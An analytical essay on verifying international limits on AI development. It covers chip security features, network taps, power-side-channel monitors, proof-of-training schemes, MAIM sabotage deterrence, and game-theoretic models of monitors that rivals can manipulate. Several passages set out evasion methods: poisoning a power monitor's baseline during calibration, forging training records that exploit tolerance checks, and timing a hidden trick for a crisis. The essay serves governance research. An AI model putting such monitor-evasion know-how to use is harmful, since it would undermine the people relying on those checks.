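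Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features in AI chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state can hide a building. The table separates some of the mechanisms within these layers and combines others.

| Mechanism | How a state could falsify it | What could contradict the falsehood | Maturity |
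|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and inspections | Divert chips before inspectors count them | Factory records, whistleblowers | Usable now, given access |
| Security features in chips | Extract a chip's key and sign false logs | Power sensors, network taps | On sale, but probably breakable |
| Network taps | Hide data in encrypted traffic or send it around the tap | Power sensors, repeated calculations | Best versions need redesigned hardware |
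| Power and other physical sensors | Disguise forbidden work as permitted work | Network taps, repeated calculations | Early laboratory tests |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Forge the record of a training run | Sensor data, total chip time | Small-scale research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Use a small, loyal team and coach its answers | Technical instruments, intelligence | Ready, but of unknown reliability |
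| National intelligence | Plant false documents and restrict access | Inspections, chip counts | In use, but of unknown reliability |

A chip could sign a log of its work. It could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since replies take longer from farther away. Both methods depend on a secret key inside the chip, as do the signed readings of monitoring sensors. A host that extracts the key can make a chip in a secret data centre appear to be in a declared one. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security features in 2024. Designers often cannot repair a flaw in a chip after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips would cost $120 billion.

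Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can examine. They sample the data that chips exchange, and a large training run requires a lot of this traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record evidence of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, but the method does not detect undeclared groups.

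Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit on this traffic. Inspectors could allow, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would still carry answers to users' questions, but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run requires. The limit would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to watch the cables. It would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

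The layers of verification that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so many people could reveal a secret project of that size. A government could restrict the work to a few trusted people, which is easier when AI does more of the programming, but the government would still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

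The layers are less independent than they may appear in the table. A state that hosts the chips also controls the building, the electricity supply and the police who might arrest a whistleblower, so one security service could coordinate the deception across all of them. But each additional forgery takes more people and has to be consistent with all the others. Baker and colleagues think this redundancy could eventually make verification reliable, but only after much more research and after hostile testers have tried to break the technical layers. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined need years of development.

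### A power sensor that learned the wrong baseline

Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could identify a chip's work from its power use if a state was trying to disguise it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) has since tested disguises such as slowing training down, splitting up its most recognisable steps or mixing it with ordinary use. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that two earlier systems, which learned from labelled examples, recognised ordinary training 97 or 98 percent of the time. One of them detected only 43 percent of training that was disguised in a way missing from its examples.

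Kimpson instead trained a monitor to recognize only permitted work and raise an alarm at anything else. A probe clamped to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded the current for a total of 23.4 hours. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The weak point was the initial recording, which inspectors would make on the operator's chips. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of the samples in one set of recordings scored above it. If an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the training samples' high scores raise the threshold. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work reduced detection of one disguised run from 100 percent to zero. An operator could therefore keep the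 monitor from detecting that disguise by training for a minute and a half during a recording of about half an hour.

Nobody would notice the higher threshold, because it would also produce fewer false alarms. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not expose the problem, since the monitor would still detect more than 99 percent of that training and miss only the disguised version. A network tap running during the initial recording might reveal the deception. Inspectors could also record permitted work on their own chips, but the signals might not match those from the operator's chips.

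Kimpson's good result also needs to be repeated on a larger scale, since the test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The simulated cheater did not adjust its disguises to the monitor.

### Proving that a training run took place

Even a perfect power sensor would not show which model a data centre had trained. For that, inspectors could ask for a proof of training, a record that lets them check a run without repeating all of it. Jia and colleagues proposed an early scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which works like this:

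1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's adjustable numbers, and records which data it used since the last one.
2. An inspector chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and repeats the training steps between them.
3. The inspector accepts the segment if the repeated result is close enough to the recorded one:

distance (recorded checkpoint, repeated checkpoint) < δ

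The tolerance δ is necessary because the same training steps give slightly different results each time, partly because of the chips.

The scheme's original purpose was to help developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. A state cheating on a treaty would instead forge a record to explain what its chips had been doing. Suppose it has a data centre with 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and uses 5 million of them on a forbidden training run. It must then account for those 5 million hours with permitted work that it never did. This works only if forging the record takes far less computing than doing that work would.

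Forging a training record can take less computation than training the model. An earlier team had demonstrated a forgery that worked only under certain settings. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presented more reliable forgeries that took a fraction of the computation. They exploited inspectors' tolerance for small differences. The paper also showed that inspectors repeated only the largest training steps to save time, so a forger could influence which steps they checked. It concluded that a provably secure version would require solving open problems in the theory of machine learning. One is whether someone who already has the finished model can invent a plausible training history with less computation than training it would take.

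Choosing segments at random prevents the forger from influencing which ones are checked, but it doesn't catch every forgery. An inspector who repeats 100 of a record's 10,000 segments has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false segment if 1 percent of them are false. The chance is only 1 percent if the forger has joined two genuine records with a single false segment.

Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment of the training history, such as looking for sudden jumps and checking that the model remembers the data it has just seen. They would also require the developer to start from random numbers and use the data in a random order that the inspector can verify, which makes a false training history much harder to invent afterwards. But researchers have tested these defences only a little, and a random order can't be used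 when the model generates new training data as it learns.

Cryptography offers a stricter kind of proof. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the model or the data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it involves a long series of steps that depend on each other. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes sealed records and selective repetition instead, cites a cryptographic method that takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for a light form of retraining. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a newer zero-knowledge proof for large language models.

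Methods that repeat only a sample of the work are closer to practical use. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) take a short mathematical fingerprint of the model after every step, link the fingerprints in a signed chain and repeat a few steps at random. This slowed the training of a model with 2 billion parameters by at most 19 percent. They designed the method to help researchers trust each other's results, and it assumes that developers cannot tamper with a disguised program running on their own computers. That assumption may be reasonable for a university team, but a state's intelligence service would have far more means and reason to tamper with the program.

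*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proofs of training as still needing research and development, which seems right for agreements between rivals. Even a perfect proof would show only that the declared run took place. To rule out other runs, inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip time and look for hidden sites.

### Sabotage without an agreement

States may never agree to verified limits on AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals will restrain each other anyway, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in nearly every field, might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it might destroy them. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project to build it before it succeeded, and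 the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from starting one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious measures. A state would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power plants. Missiles and wider hostilities would come last. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival finishes developing its AI, so it needs to know how far the rival has got. They think spying on most AI companies is easy, and suggest that an undisclosed flaw in a phone or workplace chat program would be enough.

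In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this would reveal enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model built for considerably less than leading American models cost. Progress may also be too sudden for spies to report, or spread across too many laboratories for them to follow. Spying could cause a crisis, because a state that steals secrets to measure a rival's progress can also use them to catch up.

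Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new design and fail to act. Each side would also have reason to spread disinformation that understated its progress. If both know that the other might strike on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

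MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concentrates on when sabotage should begin. Hendrycks has suggested the moment when thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that companies approach this point gradually, so a rival could not easily tell when they had reached it, and that waiting until then may leave too little time to respond. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

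MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. A developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, and damage to some chips leaves the rest working. In the war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI would prefer to set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can observe these more easily. That would mean preventing advanced AI altogether and giving up some of its benefits.

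Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that in most forecasts, going from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years, which would leave time to act. They argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation. A state that refused inspections and fortified its data centres would reveal its intentions. They expect spying and threats to lead gradually to agreed verification.

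Their first point is correct, but it only partly answers Arnold. Rivals would misjudge each other without MAIM too, but if governments came to regard sabotage as a normal response, a mistaken estimate would be more likely to lead to an attack. The power grid is also a poor comparison, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, while a secret training run may produce no visible event until it is too late. Their case therefore depends heavily on the forecast of months or years, which, if right, gives spies and analysts time to correct some of their mistakes.

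### Who gains from seeming behind or ahead

Under MAIM, the leader gains most from seeming behind, because rivals have less reason to sabotage a project they think is failing. Understating progress is also easy, since a company can keep its best model for internal use and release a weaker one. Outsiders can infer only a lower bound on the developer's capabilities from the released model.

Seeming ahead in AI helps to raise money, win customers and attract allies. A lagging state might also exaggerate its progress to get better terms in negotiations. Such claims are harder to sustain once a model is released, because customers and rivals can test it. The state could instead point to large new data centres, some perhaps half empty, and say that the results are secret. But a rival that believed the bluff might attack a project that posed no threat.

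If a government wants rivals to think the country is behind, a company can undermine it by boasting to investors about a coming breakthrough. Foreign analysts then have to decide whether the boast is a leak, a sales pitch or a deliberate deception.

Others can gain by exaggerating someone else's progress in AI. Officials and companies that want more money for AI have a reason to overstate a foreign rival's progress, much as fears of a missile gap supported higher American spending in the late 1950s. A third state with a weak AI programme could plant evidence that one of the two leading states was close to superintelligence, hoping that the other would sabotage its rival's programme.

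Incentives change once states negotiate limits. Daley points out that a state that expects to lag would welcome early warning of its rival's training runs, while a leader that expects a lasting advantage would have little reason to provide that warning. If a treaty based each side's future quota on the number of chips it already had, both would gain from overstating their stocks before the first count and understating them afterwards.

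## When monitoring that can be manipulated is worse than none

A false count of a rival's AI chips or a forged report of an attack does harm only through how a government responds. Comparing a flawed monitor with no monitor therefore requires working out how a government would act in each case and how much harm its actions would cause.

### Trusting a monitor that a rival can evade

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival will cheat on an agreement. If it does, an unprepared victim suffers 100 units of harm. Precautions, such as keeping forces in reserve, cost the equivalent of 4 units and reduce the harm from cheating to 20.

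With no monitor, the victim should always take precautions, because its expected loss is then 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6, compared with 10 if it does nothing.

Now give the victim a monitor that detects 90 percent of cheating, early enough for precautions to work, and never raises a false alarm. The victim takes precautions only after an alarm, so its expected cost is

0.1 × [0.9 × (4 + 20) + 0.1 × 100] = 3.16

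The rival then finds a way to hide, and the true detection rate falls to 30 percent. If the victim doesn't know this and behaves as before, its expected loss rises to 7.72, higher than it would be with no monitor.

| Monitor | When the victim takes precautions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 6 |
| Detects 90% | Only after an alarm | 3.16 |
| Detects 30%, but the victim believes 90% | Only after an alarm | 7.72 |
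| Detects 30%, and the victim knows it | Always | 6 |

The trusting victim does better than it would with no monitor as long as the true detection rate stays above about 53 percent. A victim that knows the rate has fallen to 30 percent keeps its precautions and loses 6. Precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of cheating is above 5 percent, and that chance is still about 7 percent after the monitor detects nothing. The monitor therefore neither helps nor harms this victim. All the extra loss in the third row comes from false confidence in the monitor.

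In this example, a state that suspects manipulation should keep trusting the monitor unless it thinks manipulation is more than about 62 percent likely, because a working monitor reduces its losses so much. But this threshold assumes that the rival cheats equally often whether or not it has manipulated the monitor, and a rival that has gone to the trouble of defeating a monitor probably intends to cheat. If such a rival cheats 30 percent of the time, a state that sees a 50 percent chance of manipulation should always take precautions. Its average loss is then 8, compared with about 13 if it waits for alarms.

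Staged tests can help a state learn its monitor's true detection rate. If its own people try to sneak five violations past the monitor and it catches all five, the state can be 95 percent confident that the detection rate is above the break-even point. But this result applies only to the tricks the testers thought of. O'Neill (1991) points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that seismologists have a similar problem, because they measure their error rates on past nuclear tests that nobody tried to conceal.

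### Acting on an attack that never happened

Suppose the chance of a real attack in any week is 1 in 10,000. A monitor detects 99 percent of attacks, and in 1 of every 1,000 peaceful weeks someone fabricates an alarm. Over 10,000 weeks, the state can expect about one real alarm and ten fabricated ones, so only about 9 percent of alarms would indicate a real attack.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which O'Neill uses to show how a government should combine new evidence with what it already believed:

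odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm in an attack / chance of an alarm without one)

Here the odds that an alarm signals a real attack are 1/9,999 × 0.99/0.001, or about 0.099 to 1. A forger lowers these odds by raising the false-alarm rate, the 0.001 in the formula. A leader who hears that the monitor is "99 percent reliable" may think an alarm makes an attack 99 percent certain. If that leader retaliates after every alarm, the state will start about ten wars for each real attack it answers. Without a monitor, the state might respond too late to the real attack, but it would not start those ten wars.

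A second, independent channel can solve the problem. When both channels report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 99 percent. That figure falls quickly if forging one channel sometimes forges the other as well:

| How often forging one channel also forges the other | Chance of a real attack when both report one |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | 99% |
| 1 time in 100 | 91% |
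| 1 time in 10 | 50% |
| Half the time | 16% |
| Always | 9% |

Better sensors would barely change these figures, since each channel already detects 99 percent of attacks. The state would gain much more by finding out what the two channels share, such as a supplier, a data link or a computer. In 1979, one computer sent a test scenario to several command centres.

The fabrication rate is also unlikely to stay at 1 in 1,000. Forgers choose when to act, and they have more reason to act in a tense week, when leaders already half expect an attack. They also have more to gain if the government is known to retaliate after a single alarm. A low rate of false alarms in quiet years is therefore weak evidence about the rate in a crisis.

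### When accurate beliefs are not enough

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. One consequence is that free information cannot make a lone decision-maker worse off on average, provided that the person knows how reliable it is. This is because anyone can ignore a reading and do what they would have done without it, so they will change course only when they expect to gain. The victim that knew its monitor detected only 30 percent of cheating acted this way.

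The result does not hold in games, where other people respond to what the decision-maker knows. A variant of the hiding example shows why. The victim's payoffs are the same, but the rival now chooses whether to cheat. Cheating reduces the rival's payoff by 3, but the rival gains 10 if the victim is unprepared and 2 if the victim has taken precautions. Both sides know these payoffs and the monitor's detection rate.

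Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve by changing its own. Without a monitor, the rival can't cheat all the time, because the victim would always be prepared. It can't always comply either, because the victim would then drop its precautions and make cheating profitable. In equilibrium the rival cheats 5 percent of the time, which is just often enough to make precautions worth their cost. The table shows what happens when the victim gets a monitor:

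| Detection rate | How often the rival cheats | Victim's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 5% | 5 |
| 30% | 7% | 5.4 |
| 60% | 12% | 6.3 |
| 90% | Never | 0 |

A mediocre monitor makes this victim worse off even though the victim knows exactly how reliable it is. When the monitor detects nothing, the victim has less reason to suspect cheating, so it will stay on guard only if cheating is more common to begin with. If the monitor detects more than 87.5 percent of cheating, the rival stops cheating, because it would lose by cheating even if the victim relaxed whenever the monitor detected nothing.

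Governments do not choose at random, so these percentages are better read as the victim's uncertainty about the rival. The result also depends on the victim being unable to commit to precautions. If it could do so visibly and permanently, the rival would never cheat and the victim would lose only 4, with or without a monitor.

Secret manipulation does far more damage in this game than in the earlier example. Suppose the victim believes that its monitor detects 90 percent of cheating, but the rival has cut the rate to 30 percent. The victim relaxes whenever the monitor detects nothing, so the rival gains 4.6 on average each time it cheats and therefore always cheats. The victim's expected loss is 77. The victim had given up everything else that might have deterred this rival, so only the monitor had been keeping it from cheating.

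### Inspectors who can be wrong

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party checks whether another is obeying a rule, such as a treaty (*Inspection games in arms control*, 1996). *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) analyses such games between two countries with imperfect verification and no outside authority to enforce the agreement. One of Wittman's paradoxes is that the better the verification technology, the less often a country will use it.

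In a hypothetical case, a rival gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if an inspector catches it, so a 25 percent chance of being caught is just enough to deter it. If each inspection finds half of all violations, the inspector must inspect half the time, but a quarter of the time is enough with a method that finds every violation. Inspecting less often saves money and annoys the rival less, but it removes a margin of safety. If the rival secretly halves the detection rate of the perfect method, its chance of being caught drops to 12.5 percent and it gains 5 on average by cheating.

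O'Neill's model has two players. The inspected state knows how much it would gain from cheating undetected, but the observer knows only that the gain lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A state that the observer accuses after cheating loses 1, and one that complies gets 0. It therefore cheats if

gain × (1 − f) > f

where f is the chance that cheating leads to an accusation. The observer sees evidence of guilt that may be wrong and decides whether to accuse. O'Neill compares equilibrium behaviour under two tests:

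| | Original test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Signals guilt after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Signals guilt without a violation | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that cheating leads to an accusation | 32% | 47% |
| Chance that the other state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of real guilt after a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |

The better test prevents most cheating, but it leaves the observer less sure what a guilty signal means, because hardly anyone would dare to cheat under such a good test. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification that minimized ambiguity, and he argues that this was the wrong goal. He thinks a verification system should deter violations and avoid false accusations, even if its evidence is harder to interpret.

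When a monitor is known for deterring cheating, observers have reason to dismiss signs of cheating as faults. This helps a rival that has secretly defeated the monitor, because observers may dismiss any evidence it leaves behind. The monitor's reputation also gives some protection against forgery, because observers will be more doubtful of planted signs of cheating too.

In another of O'Neill's examples, a better test increases cheating from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. The test is especially good at avoiding false accusations, so the observer becomes more cautious and the other state takes advantage. Both sides still prefer the better test, because false accusations fall from 24 to 10 percent. More cheating therefore does not by itself show that a monitor does harm.

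Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, asks directly when it is best not to verify at all. In this model the partner may be a violator that always cheats, a complier that never does, or a "deterrable" state that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. The inspector sets the detector's threshold in advance and sticks to it. Suppose there are no incurable violators. A treaty that the partner keeps is worth 1 to the inspector, an undetected violation is worth 0, and a false accusation reduces the treaty's value to u. A system that deters cheating is then better than blind trust if

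p > (1 − u) × false-accusation rate

where p is the chance that the partner needs deterring. If a false accusation destroys half the treaty's value and happens 10 percent of the time, the inspector should trust blindly when p is below 5 percent. If a third party plants enough false evidence to raise the rate to 40 percent, the limit rises to 20 percent.

That formula compares blind trust with only one setting of the detector. Weissenberger also considers higher thresholds, which produce fewer false accusations but deter less. Blind trust beats all of them only if exposing a violation does not reduce its damage. Otherwise the inspector should at least react to very strong evidence.

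This seems a good general argument for keeping some monitoring, but it assumes that very strong evidence of cheating almost never appears against innocent partners. A skilled forger can fabricate such evidence. O'Neill also objects to models in which a government commits to a threshold in advance, because it would sometimes have to accuse a partner it believed innocent. The government will probably break that commitment unless something forces it to comply.

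### Saving a deception for a crisis

A monitor's record in ordinary times may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a crisis. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) considers a state that has a means of surprising its rival, such as a double agent or a broken code, but may reveal it by using it. The state knows what is at stake today but not when the stakes will be higher, and it has to decide whether to act now or wait.

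The best policy in Axelrod's model is to set a threshold and act only when the stakes reach it. Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game in which waiting for a better roll costs money, so a player can wait too long. On average, a player makes $7 by accepting any roll and $8.25 by waiting for a three or higher, but loses $3 by waiting for a six.

Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, later turned this into a formula for the value of a secret way into a rival's computers:

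V = q × G / [(1 − wP) + q × w × (P − S)]

Here q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do. P is the chance that an unused trick still works a year later, and S is the chance that it still works after use. The discount factor for later gains is w, typically 0.9.

The formula also applies to a hidden way of fooling a monitor. Suppose the stakes in any year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, an unused trick has a 90 percent chance of surviving the year, and using it halves that chance. The deceiver does best to wait for stakes of 16 or more, so it leaves the monitor alone in two years out of three, and the monitor builds up a record of readings unaffected by the trick. Axelrod warns that leaders may become overconfident in their ability to predict an opponent just when the stakes grow large, and thinks that better observation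 may increase the potential for deception. One plausible reason is that a state relies more on an instrument that has worked well.

A defender can disrupt this plan by making tricks stop working sooner. If frequent retraining of an AI model cuts the chance that a trick still works after a year from 90 to 30 percent, the deceiver's best threshold for using it falls from 16 to 2. The deceiver will then use the trick sooner, over something less important, and the defender may discover it before a crisis.

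Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, fits this pattern. It briefly changed the centrifuges' speed to damage them and kept the change from showing on the control panel, so the operators' own monitor misled them. The worm went undetected for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev think it probably had a short useful life, because it relied on four unknown software flaws that someone might have fixed at any time. This gave the attackers a reason to use it quickly. But one case chosen after the event is a weak test of the theory, particularly since the stakes were also high.

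In peacetime, a deceiver may have less reason to save a trick for an important event, because such events are rare and the trick may stop working before one comes. Axelrod notes that a state could instead use the trick to influence a rival's military spending. Axelrod also suggests that treaty drafters divide disarmament into stages of roughly equal importance, so that neither side would gain much more by surprising the other at one stage than at any other.

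### Tests that allow for some cheating

Inspectors who expect falsification can design a test that accounts for it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models this problem, motivated partly by car makers that had programmed vehicles to emit less during official tests. In the model, an inspector wants to approve only those who meet a standard, while the inspected party wants approval regardless. The inspected party can secretly falsify what the test measures, but bigger lies take more resources. The inspector announces the test in advance, and both sides know how many resources each lie would take.

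They find that the best test sets a pass mark stricter than the true standard, so that some compliant parties must also exaggerate their compliance to pass. Imagine a treaty that allows 100 missiles. Hiding each missile takes effort, and approval is worth the effort of hiding at most ten. If the inspectors pass any state that appears to have 90 missiles or fewer, a state with 101 would have to hide 11, so it doesn't try. A state with 97 hides seven and passes. The inspectors accept many false counts but still correctly judge whether each state is within the treaty limit.

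This stops working when lying barely reduces a state's payoff. If hiding a missile reduces it by only 0.05, a state with 150 missiles could hide them all for a total loss of 7.5 and still come out ahead, so no pass mark would deter it. The best test then has to approve some violators. If lying reduces the payoff even less, the test must also reject some states that comply, and if lying doesn't reduce it at all, the test provides no information.

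Even then, the inspector is no worse off than with no test, because an inspector who expects the other state to lose nothing by lying ignores the result. This is Blackwell's point again, and it fails again when inspectors don't know that someone has found an easy way to fool their software, because they will believe the results. Detecting the falsification itself would help most in such cases, and Perez-Richet and Skreta show that it is the only way to get useful information when a state loses nothing by lying.

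### Openness and security

Inspectors who suspect that a rival is fooling their remote instruments can ask to see more for themselves, but the rival may have good reasons to refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other watches. The first state can open itself to inspection, which makes secret arming easier to detect but may also reveal weaknesses that would help the other state in a war. In the model, monitoring can miss real arming but never produces a false alarm, so the model doesn't cover planted evidence.

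An agreement has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the watching state prefers to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. To deter cheating, the agreement must roughly satisfy

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming

Suppose a year of secret work costs the cheat 1 and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 60, which would become known at once. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. If exposure ends a deal worth 20 to the cheat, the chance of exposure must be at least 25 percent to deter cheating. Since a successful project reveals itself, the monitor has to detect only about 17 percent of unsuccessful work each year. If the rival can reduce that detection rate to 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile and the deal fails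 unless inspectors get more access.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between openness and security in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. In their account, it had no forbidden weapons programme to hide but feared the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of those years covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

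The Soviet Union had similar fears, and from 1946 to 1970 it usually rejected on-site inspection as an excuse for espionage, according to the National Reconnaissance Office. Some of that fear was reasonable, because the same data are often useful for both verification and espionage. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, from the 1980s, gives the example of the radio signals that missiles send back during test flights. American analysts used them to measure how heavy a load a missile could carry, which the SALT II arms treaty limited. The signals also helped them estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not cover but which mattered greatly to military planners. In the mid-1970s, after Soviet spies learned how much the Americans could intercept, Moscow began to encrypt the signals.

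Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why this conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. They assume that a technology affects agreements in two ways, other things being equal. If its military and civilian forms look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If armed forces and the civilian economy use it everywhere, inspectors will see more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. They compare 24 military technologies:

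| | Limited to a few uses | In use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military form easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited access |
| **Military form hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

The bottom right corner of the table is the framework's "dead zone", where a technology is both hard to recognise as a weapon and in wide civilian use. The evidence for the framework comes from case studies in which researchers had to judge how recognisable and how widespread each technology was, and politics could explain some of the pattern. Still, the framework helps to explain why manipulation can prevent an agreement as well as mislead a state. A good disguise makes a weapon harder to recognise,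 so inspectors need closer access to get the same assurance. States may tolerate that access for nuclear material, but for a technology already in wide civilian use it may be more than any state will accept.

### Keeping or dropping a monitor that a rival can manipulate

The best argument that manipulable monitoring is worse than none is that the rival knows about the flaw and the victim doesn't. The rival can wait to exploit it, as in Axelrod's model, until the victim has disbanded its reserves or signed a treaty it would otherwise have refused. The victim mistakes every undetected violation for compliance, so it grows more confident over time.

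Critics of Cold War arms control thought something like this had happened. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that confidence in satellites led Washington, by the late 1960s, to consider agreements it would have thought unverifiable ten or twenty years earlier. It also complained that officials assumed the mere possibility of detection would deter Moscow. The foundation was campaigning for stricter verification, and its argument gives a reason to expect false confidence but doesn't prove that such confidence did any damage. American satellites did photograph a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk, which both the Reagan administration and its arms-control critics accepted as a clear violation.

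The best argument for keeping such a monitor is that evading it is burdensome. A state that must hide a nuclear test has to dig a cavity, keep the yield small and trust the diggers to stay silent. O'Neill proves that, for any test and any payoffs that fit the model's assumptions, making cheating more burdensome makes it less likely. A monitor can therefore deter some cheating even if it rarely catches anyone.

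This deterrent effect could outweigh the harm from a good deal of false confidence. In the hiding example, the victim that wrongly trusted its monitor had an expected loss of 7.72, compared with 6 for a victim with no monitor. Both figures assume a 10 percent chance of cheating. If the trouble and risk of evading the monitor lowered the chance of cheating below about 7.8 percent, even the overconfident victim would be better off with the monitor. But this works only if manipulation is difficult or uncertain to succeed. A rival that has tested an easy trick on its own copy of the victim's software is largely undeterred, and the victim still trusts the monitor.

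A state can also keep both its monitor and its precautions, so it seldom has to choose between trusting the monitor and switching it off. It can avoid most of the harm by discounting the readings. This is harder in practice than in the example, because the monitor's existence may lead legislators to cut the budget for precautions. SIPRI warned that the opposite reaction, seeking certainty through ever more intrusive checks, is self-defeating if pushed too far.

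The argument for keeping a monitor that can be manipulated is usually stronger for detecting hidden cheating than for warning of an attack, since a state with some reserves left can survive a missed violation and correct its mistake. But a government that would launch missiles based on a single warning channel that someone else can forge would be safer without that channel, because it could not take back the launch.
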